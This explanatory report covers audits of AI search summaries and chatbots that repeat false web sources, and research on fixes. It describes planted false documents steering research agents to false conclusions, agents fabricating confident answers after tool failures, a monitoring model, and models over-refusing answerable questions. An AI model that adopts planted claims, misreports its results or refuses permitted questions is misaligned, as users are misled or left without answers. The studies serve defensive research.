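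The evidence that retrieved pages caused the failures is incomplete. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have misled Claude, but if honest reporters had ignored a story, searches about it would also return more state media and the story would be harder to debunk. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI may have accurately repeated a page that named *Le Point*, but NPR doesn't identify the page Meta AI used.

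In a separate test in Mandarin, NewsGuard asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, and Copilot cited a fake news site whose headline gave the number as 8 million. This looks like a clearer case of a source-caused error because the cited page contains the error, although NewsGuard didn't rerun the question without the page. When NPR asked in English about a similar petition, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

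Google told NPR that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first point is a good reason not to treat the result as a general error rate, but it doesn't excuse the failures. By the time NPR published, Bing no longer produced summaries for the failed queries NPR had shared with Microsoft, and Google had updated some of its answers. Repeating the test with the same questions would therefore partly measure those fixes.

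Chatbots may have improved since the summer of 2025, but this is uncertain because the 2025 and 2026 tests used different questions. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reported that chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of answers in August 2025, almost twice the rate of a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. NewsGuard blamed the adoption of live web search, but the models had changed in other ways too.

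### Claims that fact-checkers were investigating

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on newer claims. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several models just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through the interface for developers.

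In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. It did not report how many questions it had asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate. The 39 are also list entries rather than single answers, and some entries cover the same mistake by as many as four models.

Most of the errors are weak evidence about bad web pages, because 32 of the 39 entries concern images or videos. Several models accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, but misidentifying a picture is different from repeating a page. OpenAI also says the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. In the clearest failure caused by a source, a Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles of a kind that Full Fact often debunks.

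Grok and one Gemini model first accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, then used Full Fact's article to correct themselves in the second round of questions. The article seems to have changed their answers, but the original error could have come from the lack of such a page rather than from a false one. Two other Gemini models still accepted the image. Grok also corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

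Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel that most people don't use. The criticism is fair, because Encarnación and colleagues found that the website and developer versions of one ChatGPT model cited almost entirely different pages. Google also said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the results can't show what users would have seen earlier.

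Full Fact got different results with more ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. No model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring problems included outdated information presented as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as applying everywhere. These problems are closer to the café error than to propaganda, but the report's overall findings don't establish whether they came from outdated pages or from training memory.

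### Conspiracy theories in AI Overviews

In September 2026, the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, published *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam. The article describes how Google handles searches about "chemtrails", the conspiracy theory that aircraft trails are part of secret weather programmes, and about 15-minute cities, an approach to urban planning that conspiracy theorists regard as a plot to monitor and control residents.

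The researchers collected the first page of Google results for a week in January 2026. Some searches were neutral, such as "15-minute cities", and others used the language of believers, such as "15 minute city segregation". They examined how each overview presented the theory and the sources it linked to.

The overviews generally rejected the theories even when the search used believers' language, though often with little explanation. They rarely mentioned the chemtrails theory. However, 12.5 percent of the overviews on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The article doesn't give the number of overviews, so we can't tell how precise that figure is. The 95 percent interval would be 2 to 47 percent if it were 1 overview in 8, but 10 to 16 percent if it were 50 in 400.

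The marking also required judgment. In the researchers' example, the overview describes control as the aspect "where critics focus their backlash". This may describe the critics accurately, so a reviewer who checked only for truth might pass it. The researchers worry that it makes an unfounded fear look like a reasonable objection.

Their comparison shows that questions with loaded wording get different overviews, but it doesn't show why. The wording can change both which pages the search returns and how the model interprets the question. One overview linked to a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist, but the link doesn't prove that the book influenced the text. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the model the same stored pages with each version of the question.

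### Why the results differ

| Audit | Questions | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claims without support on the cited pages | 11.0% of claims |
| Webb | Hard factual questions | Wrong answers | 9% of Gemini 3 overviews |
| NPR | Known foreign propaganda | Answers that did not fully debunk it | About a quarter of chatbot answers, more for search summaries |
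| Full Fact | Claims that fact-checkers were investigating | Major errors | 39 list entries, with no rate |
| Kasianenko and colleagues | Two conspiracy theories | False claims presented as one side of a debate | 12.5% of overviews on 15-minute cities |

The 11.0 and 9 percent figures are similar only by coincidence, because the first measures support and the second measures truth. Xu and colleagues found support for 89 percent of claims, while Oumi found it for 67 percent. Much of this gap may come from what the graders could read. Xu and colleagues supplied the full text of each page, while Oumi supplied only the passages that Google's links pointed to, along with the page's title and address. A claim supported by the paragraph after the linked passage would pass Xu and colleagues' test but could fail Oumi's. The questions also differed, so the gap doesn't show that either audit made a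 mistake.

The amount of good material on the web probably explains much of the variation among the other three audits. Full Fact asked its first questions before its own fact checks existed. Some of NPR's narratives had been circulating for months, which gave reporters time to correct them. Google's overviews handled the chemtrails theory, which has attracted rebuttals since the 1990s, better than the newer theories about 15-minute cities. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

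The difference between chatbots and search summaries is harder to explain. A chatbot may run more searches and open more pages before it answers, and Walters and colleagues found fewer outdated answers when models did so. This explanation is a guess, because NPR didn't record how much each product read.

Researchers could estimate how often deployed systems repeat false sources by using data that Xu and colleagues have already released, which include the claims that the cited pages supported. They could check a few hundred of these claims, chosen at random, against better sources to see how many were false, at least for trending searches in the spring of 2026.

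## Choosing a fix and checking that it works

A fix should target the step that failed. In the café example, ranking the Linden Café's own page higher would not have helped, because the model needed to open it. Most fixes also have a drawback, usually that the system stops giving some right answers it would otherwise have given.

| Fix | What it repairs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
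| Don't search | Questions that no page can settle, such as a chatbot's surname | News that the model can't know from training | Training memory contains the same error |
| Don't answer | Data voids and false premises | Answers to odd but sensible questions | The system doesn't recognise the problem |
| Filter or rank sources | Bad pages that compete with good ones | First-hand advice, for example from forums | The false page looks reputable |
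| Label reliability | Claims with no sign of who is behind them | The work of rating sources | The model ignores the label, or a publisher fakes it |
| Tell the model to verify | Hasty reading and reliance on one page | Extra searches and some false rejections | Other pages repeat the falsehood |
| Add a second checker | Claims that the evidence contradicts or doesn't contain | Time, money and some rejected right answers | The checker sees the same bad evidence |
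| Retrain the model | Habits that affect many questions | Training data, and new training for each model | The model learns to refuse too often or too rarely |
| Warn the user | Doubts that the system can't resolve | The user's time | The model never notices a reason for doubt |

### Not searching or not answering

xAI's instruction not to search for Grok's identity removes a search that could never succeed. Google's restrictions of 2024 mostly stop the answer instead, and Google says it designed AI Overviews to appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses".

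Google had used this approach before AI Overviews existed. A search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln once produced a featured snippet with accurate information about Lincoln's death. Google trained its systems to detect questions with false premises like this one and showed 40 percent fewer snippets for them, so most of the snippets still appeared.

Users lose little when Google withholds an AI Overview, because they still get the ordinary search results. If a chatbot declines to answer, they may get nothing, so the same rule for withholding answers can be too strict for a chatbot.

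### Filtering and ranking sources

Ranking sources is gentler than blocking forums, which removes good advice along with the jokes. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its type of source:

ranking score = similarity × reliability

Government pages were assigned a reliability of 0.90 and user-generated content 0.40. Suppose a patient's forum post about coping with a side effect has a similarity of 0.90, and a general government page has 0.50. Multiplying similarity by reliability gives the post a score of 0.36 and the government page 0.45, so the less relevant page ranks first.

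The researchers tested the formula on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which made false claims. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48 to 72 percent. But the false documents still took 14 of the 50 top places, down from 16, and results got worse for two questions. The test was easy because every false document carried a low-reliability label. A publisher who obtained a better label could avoid the penalty.

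Other systems estimate the reliability of each source instead of each type of source. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a weighted vote, in which a few reliable sources can outvote an error that appears in more sources. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) adjusts each source's score according to user feedback, which helps only if users notice the errors. A source with a good record can also have outdated pages. The tourist guide, for example, may have been right about the café for years before its page went out of date.

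Filtering by type of source, such as banning forums, also leaves the more persuasive falsehoods in place. In *DRNOISE* (2026), GPT-5.4 deferred to a false claim 84.0 percent of the time when it came from a trade publication and 54.3 percent of the time when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post.

### Whether models use reliability labels

A label helps only if the model acts on it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a particular number and measured how far each model changed its answer. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

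The models had some ability to judge a site's reliability but made little use of it in their answers. When asked to rate a site's reliability first, they gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with a reference scale, but the correlation between reliability and the change in their answers rose only to 0.089. Newer and larger models were better at judging whether a number was plausible, but not at taking the source into account. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may do better.

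In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert found clearer preferences when they gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. The two results are compatible, because a model may distinguish a government agency from a social media user but not a careful newspaper from a careless one. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) also reports that models had trouble telling sites of medium credibility from better and worse ones.

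Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preferences that Schuster and colleagues found, so a company that relies on labels should also remove copies of the same claim. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent while keeping at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences.

### Telling the model to abstain

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models on the same questions with sound, missing and misleading evidence. The misleading version replaced the right answer in one of five passages with a plausible wrong one, such as another singer's name. The other four didn't contain the answer, so the model should have abstained.

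Models told to abstain when the passages lacked enough information answered at most 1 percent of the questions with missing evidence but 41.6 percent of those with misleading evidence. The instruction doesn't rule out a false passage, which can contain enough information to answer the question. It wouldn't rule out the old guide either, because the guide gives a closing time.

Setiawan then had the models answer without any passages and abstain if that answer conflicted with the one based on the passages. This lowered the answer rate on misleading evidence to 13.3 percent, but also discarded 49.8 percent of the right answers the models had given with sound evidence. Another check used a second model to look for contradictions between the passages and the unaided answer. It discarded 31.0 percent of the right answers, with an answer rate of 14.0 percent on misleading evidence. Both checks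 depend on what the model remembers, which is a poor standard for judging facts it had to look up.

Even missing evidence can be hard for a model to recognise. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) covers 12 models that were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of those questions, and refused up to 29.7 percent of the questions that the documents did answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that a question can also be partly answerable. If the pages give the café's hours but not its owner's name, the model should give the hours and abstain on the name.

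### Verification prompts and claim checks in research agents

Research agents run many searches on one question and then write a long report, so they have more chances to encounter falsehoods and to detect them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents adopt false conclusions and tested two defences.

The researchers took 100 tasks from an existing test set and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro invent a false conclusion for each. One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion was that a new setting in a chemistry program solved the problem and that 92 percent of research groups in the field had adopted it. DeepSeek then wrote documents that supported the conclusions, varying the supposed publisher and the format. The researchers confirmed that every conclusion was false and kept only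 documents that five models with web search had identified as misleading, 5,933 in total.

They added these documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each agent with three different models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion rather than just mentioning it. The AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.7 percent of 300 sampled reports.

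No report reached the false conclusion without the planted documents. On average, 54.7 percent of reports reached it with one planted document and 58.3 percent with five. The researchers used up to three when they varied other conditions.

| What varied | Average share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Publisher's standing | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Format | Research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
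| Place in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
| Time of arrival | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |

Moving a false document down the list therefore did almost nothing, so a ranking fix has to push it out of the results. The effect of timing suggests that further research sometimes displaces a falsehood, so evidence that arrives late needs its own check. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as files, also adopted false conclusions, at a rate of 54 percent for publishers of high standing and 8 percent for those of low standing.

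For the first defence, the researchers added a verification prompt to the task, instructing the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified and to rely on an important claim only if a primary source or several independent sources supported it. Otherwise, the agent had to qualify the claim or leave it out. For the other defence, a second agent checked the finished report. It listed the important claims, searched for evidence on each, kept those it found support for, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest.

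The researchers tested both defences on DeerFlow, with 100 tasks for each model. The table gives the percentage of reports that adopted the false conclusion.

| | No defence | Verification prompt | Claim check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range for the three models | 60–76 | 37–57 | 20–58 | 15–62 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 76 | 57 | 58 | 62 |

Using both defences worked best for the other two models. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination did slightly worse than either defence alone, though a gap of four or five reports in 100 could be due to chance. A weakness of the claim check was that the checking agent used the same model and search results as the original agent, so it could find the false document again and take it as support.

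All three models were among the five that had identified every document as misleading, partly because the researchers discarded any document that a model failed to identify. Still, the agents often accepted claims that the same models could recognise as false when checking was their only task. A checker with a different search system might use that ability better.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the defences removed or weakened true claims. The verification prompt could easily do this, since many true claims have only one source. Their results show that the defences reduce the adoption of false conclusions, but not whether they make reports better overall.

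### A second model that watches for tool errors

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested a monitor that steps in while an agent is working. They gave four agents 30 tasks that required files, databases, web requests and other tools, and made one tool fail in each run. The nine kinds of fault included refused access, timeouts and truncated data. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

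Across 2,100 faulty runs, the agents found the right answer in 18.9 to 67.6 percent, depending on the model, usually by retrying or using another route. They gave a confident wrong answer in 5.5 to 25.9 percent. In the rest, they failed honestly, for example by reporting that the data was unavailable.

Truncated data was the most dangerous fault. It led to confident wrong answers in 38.3 percent of runs, compared with 15.3 percent when the system denied access to a file. In one case, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows. The researchers call all confident wrong answers fabrications, but this one was a source-caused failure, since the agent had correctly added up the rows it received.

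To test whether the content of the result was responsible, the researchers kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Confident wrong answers occurred in 35.2 percent of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8 percent with an empty result, and 16.0 percent with a message that the data was unavailable. A tool that reports how many rows the full result should contain might therefore prevent some of these errors with less computation than a second model.

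The monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. After an error appeared, it reviewed each step and could suggest a different approach. Before the agent submitted its answer, a program checked whether the main values appeared in the tools' output and recalculated simple totals. The monitor then checked whether the agent had answered the right question. If an answer failed, the agent could revise it once.

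The table compares the monitor against its program checks alone and against a simple prompt that told agents to report missing data and never invent a value.

| | No fix | Honesty prompt | Monitor without the final model check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 45.6% | 44.9% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Confident wrong answers | 17.3% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Confident wrong answers with truncated data | 38.3% | 40% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

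The full monitor was the best fix overall, but it did little about truncated data. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault because no error message had appeared. The program checks couldn't help either, since an answer calculated from half the rows matches those rows. They would pass "closes at six" for the same reason.

The monitor also made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agents took 11 steps. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 6.9 percentage points fewer confident wrong answers but also 5.7 points fewer right ones. Some of the Llama agents' large gains may have come from a better model's advice rather than from the checking.

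An earlier version, which only asked the monitoring model whether an answer was fabricated, shows why the program checks matter. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected right ones. Kaynar and colleagues don't report how the final version affected runs without a fault. It probably did little harm in those runs because it acts only after an error, but a company would need to test that.

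### Training models to recognise insufficient evidence

Ordinary training can discourage abstention. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a common reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a different reward, with training questions that came with or without the necessary passages. A model received 0.5 for using the required format and another 1 for correctly judging whether the passages were sufficient. If they were sufficient and the model recognised this, it could also receive more for the right evidence and answer. A lucky guess from insufficient passages received only the 0.5 for format.

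The researchers compared their method with TrustAlign and ARENA on the small model Qwen3-4B. HotpotQA contains questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and QASPER contains questions about research papers. The table gives the percentage of questions each version handled correctly, meaning it abstained or added a clear disclaimer when the evidence was missing.

| Training method | HotpotQA, evidence present | HotpotQA, evidence missing | QASPER, evidence present | QASPER, evidence missing |
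|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 60.8 | 78.8 | 42.2 |
| TrustAlign | 11.5 | 96.6 | 36.8 | 61.0 |
| ARENA | 90.5 | 38.7 | 73.5 | 20.7 |
| GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 74.9 |

Testing only questions with missing evidence would make TrustAlign look like the best method on HotpotQA, even though it made the model nearly useless on questions where the evidence was present. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains how this can happen. The model can easily earn a reward by abstaining, but to answer well it must both accept the evidence and use it correctly. The paper proposes training on sufficient evidence mixed with irrelevant passages, so that the model learns to answer from imperfect material.

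Training can also encourage a model to keep searching. In *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model reviewed its own search during training and identified what was still missing. It averaged 0.429 on ten question sets, compared with 0.345 for the best rival method, and did not need the review step after training.

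These methods address missing evidence but not false evidence. A model trained to check whether its sources contain an answer may still accept what the old guide says. Retraining is also impractical for many companies. They have to repeat it for every new model, they can't apply their own training method to a model they rent, and later training for other purposes may undo the benefit.

### Leaving the check to the user

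A warning is useful when it includes something specific to check, such as "This time comes from an undated guide, so call the café first." A list of links is less useful. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), research reports by 14 models usually linked to working, relevant pages but did worse on factual accuracy. When the models searched more, accuracy fell, but the links looked no less convincing.

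Google is adding support for "Preferred Sources" to AI Overviews and using its "Highly Cited" label for original reporting more widely, according to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*. These changes may help users find where a story began, but a widely cited report can still be wrong.

### Testing a fix on two sets of questions

A tester should run every fix on questions with false sources and questions with accurate ones. The accurate sources should include some that look doubtful, such as a helpful forum post or surprising news, because a cautious model is most likely to reject those. The tester should use the same questions and stored results before and after the change, and none of them should have been used to design the fix.

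Suppose a company tests a new verification prompt and gets these invented results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the error when the source is false | 40% | 15% |
| Answers correctly when the source is sound | 95% | 88% |

The prompt seems to gain 25 percentage points and lose only 7. But the result depends on how often users' questions meet a false source. If 1 question in 100 does, then among 10,000 questions:

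- The prompt prevents 100 × 0.25 = 25 errors.
- It adds 9,900 × 0.07 = 693 errors, counting every lost right answer as an error.

Total errors would rise from 535 to 1,203. The prompt breaks even when the errors it prevents equal the errors it adds. If p is the share of questions that meet a false source:

0.25p = 0.07(1 − p), so p = 0.07 ÷ 0.32 = about 22 percent

An audit can help estimate p. If 6 percent of a chatbot's answers repeat an error from a source, and the chatbot repeats the error 40 percent of the time when it retrieves a false source, then about 15 percent of questions lead it to one. The prompt would still do more harm than good at that rate, so the company could use it only for subjects on which false pages are common, such as unfamiliar health products.

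GRACE's results on QASPER illustrate the same arithmetic with real data. Training raised the score by 32.7 points when evidence was missing and lowered it by 4.6 points when evidence was present, so the gains and losses cancel out when 12 percent of questions lack evidence. In the test set, 17 percent did, and overall accuracy rose from 72.5 to 74.4 percent. If an abstention counts as an error, the gains and losses from Setiawan's conflict check cancel out only when roughly 64 percent of questions come with misleading evidence, even among questions that the models could answer from sound passages.

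The sound set usually needs to be larger than the false one, because a small loss on sound questions affects many more users. Suppose the tester used 200 sound questions before the change and a different 200 after it. The 95 percent interval for the 7-point loss would run from about 1.6 to 12.4 points, and the break-even share could be anywhere from 6 to 33 percent. With 1,000 questions each time, the break-even share would fall between 16 and 27 percent. Using the same questions both times would usually narrow that range further.

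### When some errors do more harm

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for café hours, where a wrong time and a missing answer are both minor problems. But errors are not equally bad if a false source could lead someone to take a dangerous dose of medicine, while losing a right answer only means that the chatbot refuses and sends them to a pharmacist.

At 1 false source per 100 questions, the prompt prevents 25 errors and adds 693, so it is worth using only if a prevented error is at least 28 times as harmful as an added one. If a dangerous answer does 50 units of harm and a refusal does 1, the prompt prevents 1,250 units of harm and adds 693, so the company should use it even though it makes the chatbot less accurate overall. With these weights, the break-even share of questions with a false source falls from 22 percent to about 0.6 percent.

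This result depends on what replaces the lost right answers. If the prompt makes the model reject an accurate page and give a dangerous dose from memory, that error also does 50 units of harm. If 12 of the 693 lost answers were replaced by such errors, the added harm would reach 1,281 units and the prompt would again be a bad choice. A tester therefore has to count refusals and wrong answers separately, and read the wrong answers to see how much harm they could do.
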